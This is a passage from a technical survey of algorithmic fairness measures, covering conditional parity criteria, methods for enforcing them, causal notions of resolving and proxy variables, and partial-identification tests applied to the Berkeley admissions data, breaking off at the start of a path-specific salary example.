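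| Criterion | Compared within each stratum | How the strata are combined | Who names the permitted variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained and unexplained gap | The groups' acceptance rates | Average of signed gaps | The law or domain experts |
| Conditional statistical parity | The groups' acceptance rates | Not combined; parity must hold in each | Whoever applies it |
| Conditional fairness | The groups' acceptance rates | Average of absolute gaps | Decision-makers or inspectors |
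| Conditional demographic disparity | One group's share of the accepted and of the rejected | Weighted average | Courts, case by case |

Conditional statistical parity is another name for conditional parity when the decisions are yes-or-no. The other three criteria each produce a number, and they can give conflicting results for the same decisions.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women apply to department 1, and everyone else applies to department 2. Department 1 admits 60% of each sex and department 2 admits 20% of each. The university then admits 52% of men (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and 28% of women (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20), a gap of 24 percentage points.

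Žliobaitė and colleagues calculate what the gap would be if each department admitted both sexes at a single rate P\*(z) and people still applied where they do now:

explained gap = Σ over z of [P(Z = z | man) − P(Z = z | woman)] × P\*(z)

For P\*(z) they take the plain average of the two sexes' rates in that department:

P\*(z) = ½ [P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Z = z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Z = z)]

The unexplained gap, which they call "bad discrimination", is the total gap minus the explained gap. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders used the same formula in a 2013 article, and Žliobaitė restates it in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015).

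In the example, the explained gap is 0.6 × 60 − 0.6 × 20, or 24 points, so department explains the whole gap. If department 1 instead admits only 50% of its women, the university's rate for women falls to 26% and the gap grows to 26 points. The average rate in department 1 is then 55%, so the explained gap is 0.6 × 55 − 0.6 × 20, or 21 points, and 5 points remain unexplained.

The explained part shrank by three points, although nobody changed where they applied, because the formula assumes that a fair department 1 would have admitted fewer men as well as more women. Other assumptions about the fair rate give different answers, even with the same permitted variable. The pooled rate below assumes that the university has equal numbers of male and female applicants.

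| Assumed fair rate in department 1 | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rate, 60% | 24 | 2 |
| Pooled rate, 58% | 22.8 | 3.2 |
| Average of the two rates, 55% | 21 | 5 |
| Women's rate, 50% | 18 | 8 |

Women's overall rate was 26% but would have been 28% if they had been treated like the men, which gives the figure of 2 points. The figure of 8 points is how much higher the men's overall rate was than it would have been if they had been treated like the women.

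Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that there is no unique way to find the correct acceptance rate, and they justify using the average with a model of bias. In the model, an assessor scores every applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. If the men and women applying to a programme are equally able, the bonus raises the men's acceptance rate by about as much as the penalty lowers the women's, so the average of the two rates is close to the unbiased rate.

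Žliobaitė and colleagues reject the pooled rate because it penalises programmes that are popular with women. In their example, medicine admits 15% of its 800 women applicants and 25% of its 200 men. The average of the two rates is 20%, but the pooled rate is 17% because most of the applicants are women, whom the assessors marked down. An algorithm that admitted 17% of each sex to medicine would satisfy conditional parity given programme, but it would replace the bias against women with a bias against medicine. This is a milder form of the problem with an insurer who charges by zip code alone. Their model suits a lender who can approve everyone who qualifies. They concede that where places are limited, as in university admissions, keeping the number of people admitted fixed may be more reasonable.

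They also assume that all the bad discrimination in the records is direct. If department 1 had discouraged women from applying, the formula would still count the resulting gap as explained.

### What counts as an explanation

Under this formula, a permitted variable explains part of a gap if it correlates with both the protected attribute and the decision. Many variables do so without justifying any of the gap. Žliobaitė and colleagues show this with the Adult data, American census records that researchers use to predict who has a high income. Women in the data work an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4, and hours explain some of the gap in income. The attribute "relationship" explains a good deal more, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so holding it fixed comes close to holding sex fixed. Race explains none of the gap because it is almost unrelated to sex.

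They conclude that there is "no objective truth" about which attribute is the more reasonable explanation, and they leave the choice to the law or to domain experts. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, do the same, giving education as an example of a permitted variable and marital status as a forbidden one.

Researchers who run experiments usually have no such expert to consult. For the Adult data, Xu and colleagues permit occupation, while *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) permits education. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders left occupation out when they combined several attributes of the same data, because it was too closely tied to gender, but elsewhere in the article they list it among the attributes weakly related to gender. For the COMPAS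 data on reoffending, Xu and colleagues permit the degree of the charge, and Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues permit the number of prior convictions.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues call their choices of variables arbitrary, but they did consider how strongly each candidate correlates with the protected attribute and the outcome. A strong correlation with both, they reasoned, could be evidence of an explainable difference. The variable "relationship" would meet this criterion very well.

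Xu and colleagues call their permitted variables *fair variables* and describe them as facts settled before the decision, "such as users' choices". They leave the choice of variables as open as Ritov, Sun and Zhao do, and consider it an advantage that decision-makers or inspectors can pick any they like.

### Averaging over strata

Conditioning can reveal a gap as well as explain one. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give the example of a lender who approves half of all men and half of all women:

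| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic parity holds exactly, but men do 20 points better at every income level. The women have much higher incomes, but the lender's harsher treatment of them cancels that advantage. The explained gap is −20 points, meaning that women would have led by 20 if the lender had treated both groups equally at each income level. The unexplained gap is +20. Ghassemi and colleagues say the process appears to discriminate against women if applicants at the same income level are equally qualified. If the women had larger debts than men with the same income, comparing applicants at equal income would not settle whether the lender discriminates.

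Rearranging the formula of Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders shows why the unexplained gap is exactly 20 here:

unexplained gap = Σ over z of ½ [P(Z = z | man) + P(Z = z | woman)] × (men's rate at z − women's rate at z)

The unexplained gap is a weighted average of the gaps within strata. Each stratum's weight is the share of each group that falls in it, averaged over the two groups. Gaps with opposite signs can cancel, as in Bickel and colleagues' example of two biased departments. Suppose department 1 admits 60% of men and 50% of women, and department 2 admits 20% of men and 30% of women. If the departments have equal weight, the unexplained gap is zero.

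Xu and colleagues avoid this by dropping the signs:

ΔCF = Σ over z of P(Z = z) × | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Z = z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Z = z) |

With equal numbers of men and women, ΔCF in this last example is 10 points. It is zero only if parity holds in every stratum, but it doesn't show which group is worse off. An auditor can't tell from ΔCF alone whether two departments both favour men or one favours men and the other favours women.

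Conditional demographic disparity turns the comparison round. As Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues define it, parity requires that within each stratum the disadvantaged group make up the same proportion of the people accepted as of the people rejected:

P(A = woman | Ŷ = 1, Z = z) = P(A = woman | Ŷ = 0, Z = z)

If a department both accepts and rejects people, this holds exactly when its acceptance rates for men and women are equal. The size of a violation, however, can differ from the gap in acceptance rates. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the university in the earlier case, where department 1 admits 60% of men and 50% of women, that department admits 480 men and 100 women and rejects 320 men and 100 women. Women are 17.2% of those it accepts and 23.8% of those it rejects, a difference of 6.6 points. In department 2, women are 80% of both groups. The average difference, weighted by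 each department's number of applicants, is 3.3 points, compared with 27 points for the university as a whole before conditioning.

If department 1 kept its admission rates but had 500 applicants of each sex, the difference would be 10.1 points instead of 6.6. The measure therefore depends on the mix of applicants as well as on how the department treats them. Its practical advantage is that someone who knows only the composition of the accepted and rejected groups can compute it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues report it as a ratio, which for department 1 would be 17.2/23.8, or 0.72, where 1 means parity.

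### More variables, thinner strata

Most decisions have several plausible permitted variables. The obvious way to hold them all fixed is to make a stratum for each combination of values, such as long hours with no experience. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) reports that the average measured discrimination in its data sets fell as the number of explanatory attributes rose, and calls this reasonable because more attributes can justify more of the discrimination. This assumes that each added attribute is a justification. A further attribute can also widen the gap. In the lender's example, adding income raises it from 0 to 20 points.

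Each added variable multiplies the number of strata. Xu and colleagues trained their model on 30,162 people in 14 occupations from the Adult data, an average of more than 2,000 people per occupation. Seven additional yes-or-no attributes would make 1,792 strata with about 17 people each on average, only five or six of them women. One decision would change the women's rate in such a stratum by nearly 20 percentage points. With more attributes, most strata would contain only one sex or only one person. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that if every person is unique, no discrimination can be observed, because there is nobody to compare anyone with.

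Strata with few people can also exaggerate a gap, even before any are empty. If a stratum has five men and five women, each with a 50% chance of acceptance, the two observed rates will differ by about 25 percentage points on average, in one direction or the other, by chance. These differences tend to cancel in a signed average over many strata, but they add up in ΔCF. Each variable the auditor adds could therefore make an employer who treats everyone alike look worse under ΔCF.

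One way to keep strata large is to group people who are similar rather than identical. Žliobaitė and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the Adult records into between 5 and 16 groups, without using sex, income or the attributes most closely tied to sex. Žliobaitė also describes using a *propensity score*, a regression estimate of how likely a person is to belong to the protected group given their other attributes. The auditor then sorts people into five bands by score. Both methods compare people who differ in ways that may matter, and someone still has to decide which attributes go into the clusters or the regression.

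Cutting a numerical variable into bands causes the same problem. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues sort defendants into those with no prior convictions, one to three, and more than three. Suppose that in the middle band, most defendants from one racial group have one conviction and most from the other have three. A court that looks only at the exact number could still fail the test.

When Z is continuous and the auditor doesn't cut it into bands, every stratum holds a single person. Shah and Peters's limit on what any test can detect, described above with the kernel test, then applies. Suppose a bank has decided on 1,000 loan applicants, whose credit scores all differ when recorded to enough decimal places. A rule that uses only the score can always reproduce all the bank's decisions by listing which exact scores to approve and which to reject. This rule satisfies conditional parity given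 the score, as any rule based only on Z does. The auditor therefore can't refute parity from the records alone, however badly one group has fared.

The auditor can go further only by assuming that applicants with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances. This assumption is reasonable for credit scores, but less obviously so for zip codes, where one street can separate two very different neighbourhoods, or for a long list of variables, where even the closest match may differ considerably.

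### Enforcing the criterion

Deleting the protected attribute does not produce conditional parity. Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated admissions in which the assessors favoured men and programme had no effect of its own, then trained a decision tree on the records without the applicants' sex. Where sex and programme were correlated, the tree used programme as a substitute for sex and reproduced the bias. They propose editing the training data within each stratum, changing some narrowly rejected women to accepted and some narrowly accepted men to rejected until both sexes have the acceptance rate P\*(z), and then training as usual. On the Adult data, this reduced the unexplained gap to nearly zero for most choices of permitted variable, and accuracy fell by at most 5%. Methods that aimed at demographic parity overcorrected, leaving men worse off than women in the same stratum. The editing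 worked less well on Dutch census data, where few attributes correlate strongly with sex.

One can also restrict the model to the permitted variables, which guarantees parity, but Ghassemi and colleagues found that predictions suffered significantly. Training a separate model for each stratum fails when strata are thin. More recent methods therefore train one model on all the data and add a penalty for unfairness:

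total loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

A larger λ buys more fairness at the cost of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues' *adversarial regularization* measures unfairness with a second model, the adversary. The main model recodes each person's data as a list of numbers and bases its prediction on that list. The adversary predicts the person's sex from the list and the permitted variable. Training alternates between improving the adversary for several steps and adjusting the main model to make the adversary's predictions worse. If the list adds no information about sex beyond what the permitted variable provides, it satisfies conditional parity, and so does any prediction that uses only the list.

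The adversary could score well by always guessing "man" in an occupation that is 80% male. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues give each man in that occupation a weight of 0.2 and each woman a weight of 0.8, so both sexes have the same total weight. They tested their method on three data sets against an earlier adversarial method that they had adapted to the task. Their method gave better combinations of accuracy and ΔCF, with the clearest advantage on the Adult data, where the permitted variable has the most values.

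Ghassemi and colleagues, most of whom work at the bank JPMorgan, object that a small penalty in this method does not guarantee a small gap. They prove that the penalty equals

E[ ( P(A = 1 | list, Z) − P(A = 1 | Z) )₊ ]

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Suppose the list contains only the yes-or-no decision, and a share p of a stratum belongs to group 1. The expression then works out to p(1 − p) times the gap in acceptance rates. A 20-point gap contributes 0.05 if the stratum is half men and half women, but only 0.0095 if it is 95% men. There is some statistical sense in giving less weight to strata where one group is scarce, because the measured gap there is less reliable. But the few women in a mostly male occupation are often the people with the complaint, and training will do least for them.

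*Optimal transport* replaces the adversary with a direct measure of the distance between the two groups' predictions, the earth mover's distance described above. Ghassemi and colleagues propose two methods. The first, FairLeap, computes this distance within each stratum and averages the results. The user can weight the strata equally, by size, or by the mean of the two groups' shares, as in the unexplained gap of Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders. Equal weights protect small strata but make the penalty more sensitive to noise in them.

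The second method, FairBiT, matches men with women on income and prediction together, at the lowest total cost. It assigns a high cost to matching people at different incomes, so it does this only when necessary. In the lender's example it is necessary, because 60% of women and only 10% of men have high incomes. The underlying definition assigns such matches an infinite cost, so taken literally it gives that example an infinite disparity. FairBiT uses a large finite cost instead, but its penalty then includes differences between the predictions for a high-income woman and a lower-income man. This pushes the model towards treating income levels alike, which conditional parity doesn't require. FairLeap does not have this problem.

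Ghassemi and colleagues compared the methods on four data sets, covering income, drug use, law school and crime rates in communities, and averaged ten runs for each setting. They looked for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results that no other result beats on both fairness and prediction. FairBiT reached the frontier on all four data sets when unfairness was measured by matching, and FairLeap with equal weights did so when it was measured by the equal-weighted average. Each method did best on the measure it was built to reduce, but also did well on the other. The method of Xu and colleagues reached the frontier only on the law school data, and only when unfairness was measured by the equal-weighted average.

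FairBiT and FairLeap also have an organisational advantage, because they need the protected attribute only during training. Xu and colleagues' model takes the attribute as an input when it makes a decision, and removing that input generally makes its predictions worse. Even during training, a separate team can hold the data on sex or race, compute how the penalty changes with the model's predictions, and pass only that result to the people who build the model.

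## Resolving variables and what data cannot show

An auditor can check most of the criteria described so far from a table of people's groups, characteristics, decisions and outcomes. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls such criteria *observational* because they depend only on how often each combination of values occurs. Two decision processes can produce identical tables even though the protected attribute influences the decision acceptably in one and unacceptably in the other. The paper therefore defines discrimination on a causal graph.

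### Resolving variables

A *resolving variable* is a permitted variable in a causal graph that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

Suppose department is a resolving variable in the three-node graph for Berkeley. The path from sex through department to admission is then acceptable, and only a direct arrow from sex to admission would be unresolved discrimination. If department is not resolving, the path through it is also unresolved discrimination, and the university fails the criterion even if every committee ignores applicants' sex.

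The definition covers any variable that is not itself resolving, so an analyst can apply it to the inputs before building a predictor. The simplest way to avoid unresolved discrimination is to use only inputs that are free of it, but this can discard a lot of useful information because many inputs reflect both acceptable and unacceptable influences.

Two choices of resolving variables give causal counterparts of familiar criteria. If there are no resolving variables, the criterion rules out any directed path from the protected attribute to the decision, which resembles demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the criterion resembles equalized odds. The causal versions ignore correlations that come from a common cause. In the disabled-driver example, the insurer's predictions violated equalized odds, but there was no unresolved discrimination because no directed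 path led from disability to the prediction.

The graph does not show which variables are resolving. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes the labels as "deliberate judgment calls" and gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may still demand certain language skills, which often depend on origin. A translation agency and a warehouse could draw the same graph, with arrows from origin to language skills and from language skills to hiring. Most people would call language skills resolving for the agency, but many would not for the warehouse.

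Labeling a variable as resolving also excuses everything that reaches the decision through it, including any mistreatment by a department that drove women away. Kilbertus acknowledges in a footnote that counting only direct effects as discriminatory is "a strong normative statement".

### Proxies and the burden of proof

A *proxy variable* is also a descendant of the protected attribute, but people judge its influence on the decision to be unacceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues list names, visual features and languages spoken at home as possible proxies. Language can therefore be a resolving variable or a proxy, depending on what the employer measures and why.

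If a directed path from the protected attribute to the decision passes through a proxy, the decision exhibits *potential* proxy discrimination. It is only potential because a proxy can influence a decision along several paths that cancel each other out. To measure the overall influence, one asks what would happen if someone set the proxy's value. With V for the proxy and R for the score or decision, there is no *proxy discrimination* if, for all values v and v′,

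P(R | do(V = v)) = P(R | do(V = v′))

If the proxy is an applicant's name, this means that the distribution of scores would be the same whichever name all applicants were given. Researchers can carry out this intervention. Kilbertus cites a randomized study by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which applications with typically white names received considerably more callbacks than those with typically African-American names. Nobody can randomize an applicant's race, and it is hard to say what doing so would mean, which is one reason to treat the proxy separately from the attribute.

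Leaving the proxy out of the inputs is enough if it influences none of the other inputs, but not if, for example, an interviewer saw the applicant's name before writing a rating that the employer then uses.

Labeling variables as resolving or as proxies goes with different defaults. From what Kilbertus and colleagues call the *skeptic viewpoint*, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. From the *benevolent viewpoint*, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose a lender uses 50 variables that depend on race, and its reviewers have had time to discuss only five. A skeptic would object to the other 45, while a benevolent reviewer would accept them. In practice, the choice of default may matter more than any of the individual labels, and it cannot be determined from the graph or the data.

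The skeptic and the benevolent reviewer can also disagree about a path whose variables are all labeled. If a path passes through both a proxy and a resolving variable, the skeptic accepts it and the benevolent reviewer rejects it. Kilbertus and colleagues say a fuller treatment would judge each path separately, but this is tedious in practice.

### Two processes, one table

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, no observational criterion can determine in general whether a prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination. This holds for both the most accurate prediction possible and the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds.

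The proof uses two models that Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in 2016. As an illustration, a lender has two figures for each applicant, X₁ and X₂. A is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and Y is +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The names of the models are also only illustrative.

| | Income model | Bonus model |
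|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or −1, equally likely | +1 or −1, equally likely |
| X₁ | Normal with variance 1; mean A + 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise A − 1 | X₂ + A |
| Y | +1 with probability σ(2X₁) | +1 with probability σ(2A) |
| X₂ | X₁ − A | Normal with mean Y and variance 1 |

In the income model, group membership affects income, X₁, and income alone determines how likely someone is to repay. X₂ is income with a point subtracted for one group and added for the other. In the bonus model, group membership affects whether someone is a reliable payer, and X₂ is an imperfect test of reliability. X₁ is the test result with a point added for one group and subtracted for the other.

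The two models produce exactly the same data. In both, about 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 repay. In the bonus model, the odds that a person repays are e^(2A) before the test, and the test result multiplies them by e^(2X₂). The product, e^(2(A + X₂)) = e^(2X₁), equals the odds of repayment in the income model. The distribution of X₁ within each group is also the same, and X₂ always equals X₁ − A, so each combination of values is as common in one model as in the other.

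In both models, the most accurate score is therefore equal to X₁. Suppose X₁ is the resolving variable. In the income model, the lender needs only X₁ to compute the score, so the score has no unresolved discrimination. In the bonus model, the lender gets the same score by adding A to X₂. Neither the arrow from A to the score nor the path from A through Y and X₂ passes through X₁, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination.

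This part of the argument depends on how the lender computes the score. If the lender in the bonus model copied X₁ from the file, every path would pass through the resolving variable, and the score would not count as discriminatory under the definition, even though each applicant's score would be unchanged. This is an awkward result for a definition meant to capture discrimination.

The equalized-odds half of the theorem is a cleaner example. The most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds is X₂ in both models. Suppose the true outcome, Y, is the resolving variable. X₂ then exhibits unresolved discrimination in the income model, where it depends directly on A, but not in the bonus model, where the only path from A to X₂ passes through Y. The verdicts are opposite even though the score, the data and the labels are the same in both models.

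### Faithfulness

The two models can match only because their numbers are chosen to cancel exactly. In the income model, A has a direct effect on X₂, yet A and X₂ are statistically independent among people with the same outcome. Both models violate *faithfulness*, the condition that variables are independent only where the arrangement of arrows in the graph makes them so.

An example from Bhadane and colleagues shows that an influence can be completely hidden in the data. In everyday terms, a committee tosses a coin for each applicant, and the result and the department together determine which sex the applicant must be to get in. Every department admits half its men and half its women, so the admission rates show no effect of sex. Yet every rejected applicant would have been admitted to the same department if they had been of the other sex.

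Researchers often assume faithfulness because exact cancellation seems unlikely in nature. If they also make the usual assumption that the graph accounts for every dependence, the independences in the data narrow the possible graphs to a class with those same independences. An auditor could then tell the income model from the bonus model. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that we should expect exact cancellation when an engineer designs a prediction, because the engineer may be trying to cancel an influence.

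Even with faithfulness, the data may not show which way an arrow points. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire and may be biased against teachers whose classes start the year at a low level. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start at a high level, and half are in poor ones, where 20% do.

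| Neighbourhood | Fired, low-level class | Fired, high-level class |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 25% | 6.75% |
| Poor | 1% | 2% |

Overall, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-level classes and the same share of those with high-level classes. But neighbourhood is a confounder, because it affects both class level and the firing decision. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had low-level classes (the average of 25% and 1%), and 4.4% if they all had high-level classes.

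If the arrow ran from class level to neighbourhood instead, neighbourhood would be a mediator, and the overall effect of class level would be the plain difference in firing rates, which is zero. The table would be the same either way. The direction is clear here because a class's test results don't move the school. Makhlouf and colleagues call a causal quantity *identifiable* if the graph and the observable data together determine its value. The effect in the teacher example is identifiable, but only because someone recorded the neighbourhood and knew where the arrows go.

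### Removing the unresolved part of a score

Suppose the graph is known and the problem is to repair a score. Let A be 1 for job applicants born in the country and 0 for immigrants, E the result of a language test, X an interviewer's rating and R the employer's score:

E = A + noise

X = 0.5A + 0.8E + noise

R = 0.6E + X

The employer needs people who speak the language well, so E is resolving. The protected attribute affects the score along three paths, and the effect along each is the product of the numbers on its arrows:

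- Through language alone: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- Through language and then the interview: 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Through the interview but not language: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Native-born applicants therefore score 1.9 points higher on average. Language accounts for 1.4 points, and the other 0.5 is unresolved. Kilbertus and colleagues propose a procedure to remove it:

1. Replace each applicant's language result with a random draw, η, from the results of all applicants. This cuts the arrow from A to E without changing how common each result is.
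2. Substitute the equations into the score, which gives R = 1.4η + 0.5A + noise.
3. Require this altered score to have the same distribution whatever the value of A. The term 0.5A then has to go, so the employer subtracts 0.5A from the original formula.
4. Choose the remaining weights to predict as accurately as possible under that constraint.

If the employer may not use A, it cannot subtract 0.5A. It also cannot infer A from the language result, because in the altered model that result is a random draw and carries no information about where the applicant was born. Within this family of formulas, the employer can then remove the unresolved influence only by giving the interview no weight.

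| Score | Effect through language | Unresolved effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6E + X | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.6E + X − 0.5A | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.6E | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Dropping the interview removes 0.8 points of influence that the employer had decided to accept. The employer could restore the average gap of 1.4 points by raising the weight on language from 0.6 to 1.4. But it would still lose whatever the interview revealed besides language and origin, such as how well an applicant understood the job. An employer that refuses to record applicants' birthplaces, perhaps to be fair, therefore has to choose between an unresolved influence and a less accurate score.

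The corrected score equals 1.4E plus noise unrelated to A, so it satisfies conditional parity given the language result. Taken literally, however, the definition of unresolved discrimination still applies to the score, because the path from A through the interview remains and the correction adds a direct arrow from A to the score. The two influences cancel, which is the violation of faithfulness that Kilbertus and colleagues expect of designed predictions. They distinguish a suspicious path from an overall influence for proxies, but they do not name the same distinction for unresolved discrimination.

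Suppose the job is in a warehouse, and reviewers relabel language as a proxy for origin. The employer then needs a different repair. To cancel the influence of E, it changes the score to X − 0.8E, which equals 0.5A plus noise. This removes the 1.4 points that the first repair kept, but keeps the 0.5 points that the first repair removed. The employer doesn't need to know A when it scores an applicant, because the correction uses only E, which is already in the formula.

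Both repairs require knowing the numbers on the arrows. If half the applicants are native-born and the noise in the language test has a variance of 1, a simple regression of interview ratings on language results gives a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.8, because being native-born raises both. An employer who subtracted 0.9E would overcorrect. Including A in the regression fixes this, unless language results and interview ratings have another common cause, such as confidence.

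The method also needs a formula in which the influence can be separated from everything else. This is easy when influences add and possible when they multiply. Kilbertus gives sin(e^(X·V)), where V is a proxy, as a case where it is unclear how to neutralize the proxy.

### Kruskal's objection

A resolving variable *blocks* any path it lies on. Blocking is a property of the graph, whereas conditioning on the variable is a statistical operation, and the two are not equivalent. Even if men and women in the same department have equal chances of admission, sex may still have a direct influence, because department choice and admission may have a hidden common cause. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the Berkeley analysis in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. Bhadane and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, later work on fairness that cites Berkeley has not addressed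 such a common cause.

Kruskal's example of such a cause was an applicant's state of residence. If residence affects both where people apply and whether they get in, department is a collider on the path from sex to department to residence to admission. Holding department fixed makes sex correlate with residence, even if the two are unrelated among all applicants. The figures below are invented to show what this can do:

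| Department and residence | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, in state | 180 | 144 (80%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Physics, out of state | 120 | 36 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| **Physics, all** | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| History, in state | 20 | 14 (70%) | 120 | 72 (60%) |
| History, out of state | 80 | 16 (20%) | 180 | 18 (10%) |
| **History, all** | 100 | 30 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |

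An analyst who saw only the two rows in bold would find the Berkeley pattern. The university admits 52.5% of men and 37.5% of women, but each department admits both sexes at the same rate. Yet within each department, women are admitted at a rate ten percentage points lower than men with the same residency status. Half of all men and half of all women are state residents, but residents make up 60% of the men and 80% of the women who apply to physics, and 20% of the men and 40% of the women who apply to history. Residents are admitted more often, so the higher share of residents among women in each department exactly offsets the discrimination against them and hides it in the department's overall rates.

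Assigning applicants to a department, instead of observing which one they chose, would reveal the gap. If someone assigned every applicant to physics, half of each sex would be in-state applicants, and physics would admit 55% of the men and 45% of the women. If the records included residence, an analyst could reach the same conclusion by comparing men and women with the same department and residence, but the Berkeley data contain only sex, department and decision.

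A hidden common cause can also create a gap in admission rates within a department whose committee treats everyone alike. The higher admission rate for women in Berkeley's department A could be due to favouritism, or the few women who applied there could have been unusually well prepared.

### The Berkeley data, fifty years later

Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley data could establish if such hidden causes were allowed. They assumed that sex may affect department, that both may affect admission, and that department and admission may share any number of unrecorded causes. They also assumed that sex shares no unrecorded causes with department or admission, and they did not consider how people came to be in the data. They then tested whether the data could have arisen without a direct effect of sex on admission.

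If there is no such arrow, sex affects admission only through department. Economists call a variable in this position an *instrument*, and Judea Pearl showed in 1995 that it leaves a trace in the data. For every department d,

P(applied to d and admitted | man) + P(applied to d and rejected | woman) ≤ 1

and the same must hold with the sexes exchanged. To see why, pick a department and sort all applicants to the university into those it would admit if they applied and those it would reject. Without a direct arrow, changing someone's sex would not move them from one category to the other, so the categories make up the same shares of men and women. The men who applied and got in all belong to the first category, and the women who applied and were turned away all belong to the second. The two shares therefore can't add up to more than 1.

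Bhadane and colleagues prove that, with two sexes, two possible decisions and any number of departments, these inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that whenever the data satisfy them, some model without the direct arrow fits the data perfectly. A violation implies that the arrow exists, given the other assumptions.

They applied the test to the six largest departments. They started by treating every possible set of proportions as equally likely, updated on the actual counts, and drew a million sets of proportions from the resulting distribution. None violated the inequalities, so the probability that the inequalities hold is almost certainly above 99.999%. Varying the starting assumption did not change this. But a model with the arrow can fit the same data, so they conclude that fairness is "undecidable".

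The near-certainty is less impressive than it looks, because the Berkeley data could hardly have given another result. The largest sum is for department C, where about 4% of all the men applied and got in and about 21% of all the women applied and did not, which adds up to 0.26. About 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there, so the sum would have risen only to 0.44 if the department had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The other five departments would have stayed even further below 1 under the same policy, so the test would still have returned "undecidable" if all six had followed it.

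That is technically correct. Some hidden trait could have led men to apply only where they would get in and women only where they would not. Nobody would believe this about a real university, but the test allows hidden causes of any strength, however implausible. The test shows that the three recorded variables cannot settle the matter without further assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that hidden causes at Berkeley were strong enough to mislead Bickel and colleagues.

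Changing the definition of fairness does not help. Bhadane and colleagues compare three definitions:

- There is no direct arrow from sex to admission.
- With department set by intervention, setting an applicant's sex would not change the rate of admission.
- With department set by intervention, no individual's result would depend on their sex.

They prove that there is no direct arrow if and only if no individual's result depends on their sex. The condition about rates is weaker, and the coin-tossing committee satisfies it but violates the other two. All three conditions imply the same inequalities, so no test based on these data can distinguish them.

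The assumption about hidden causes matters more in a Dutch case. Among 5,239 doctoral students at a large university between 2011 and 2021, 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women graduated *cum laude*, and the gap remained within academic fields. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the process is unfair if field and distinction have no hidden common cause. If they may have one, the verdict is again "undecidable". Here too the test was unlikely to give any other result, because so few students of either sex received the distinction that a violation would require more than nine tenths of the men or of the women to be in a single field. The analysis left out the sex composition of supervisory teams and committees, which the data also record.

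An ordinary statistical test either rejects a hypothesis or fails to reject it. When fair and unfair processes can produce the same data, failing to reject the hypothesis that a process is fair does not support that hypothesis, though readers often assume it does. *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this problem, proposes tests with a third possible result, "unidentifiable", and works out when such tests can be reliable. For Berkeley, the only possible results are "unfair" and "unidentifiable", because any data that a process without the direct arrow can produce could also come from a process with one.

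An analyst who wants a more informative answer can record the suspected common cause, as in the residence example, or assume a limit on its strength. Kilbertus develops tools for the second approach. They calculate how unfair a supposedly fair prediction could become if hidden common causes stay within that limit. The limit has to come from knowledge of how people apply and how committees decide, because the data cannot supply it.

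## From permitted variables to permitted causal paths

Labelling a whole variable as resolving is too coarse when the protected attribute affects that variable in two ways and people accept only one of them. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives an example with sex, education, employment and salary. Sex may affect the other three variables, education affects employment and salary, and employment affects salary. An analyst accepts that education affects the work people get, even if men and women differ in education, but objects if sex affects the work of equally educated people. The effect of sex on employment through education is then acceptable, but its direct effect is not.

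For example, suppose men have one more year of education than women on average. Each year of education adds two hours to a person's working week and $2,000 to their salary. Men also work three hours a week more than women with the same education. Each extra weekly hour adds $500 to a person's salary, and men earn $1,000 more than women with the same education and hours.

| Path from sex to salary | Contribution to the gap |
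|---|---|
| Direct | $1,000 |
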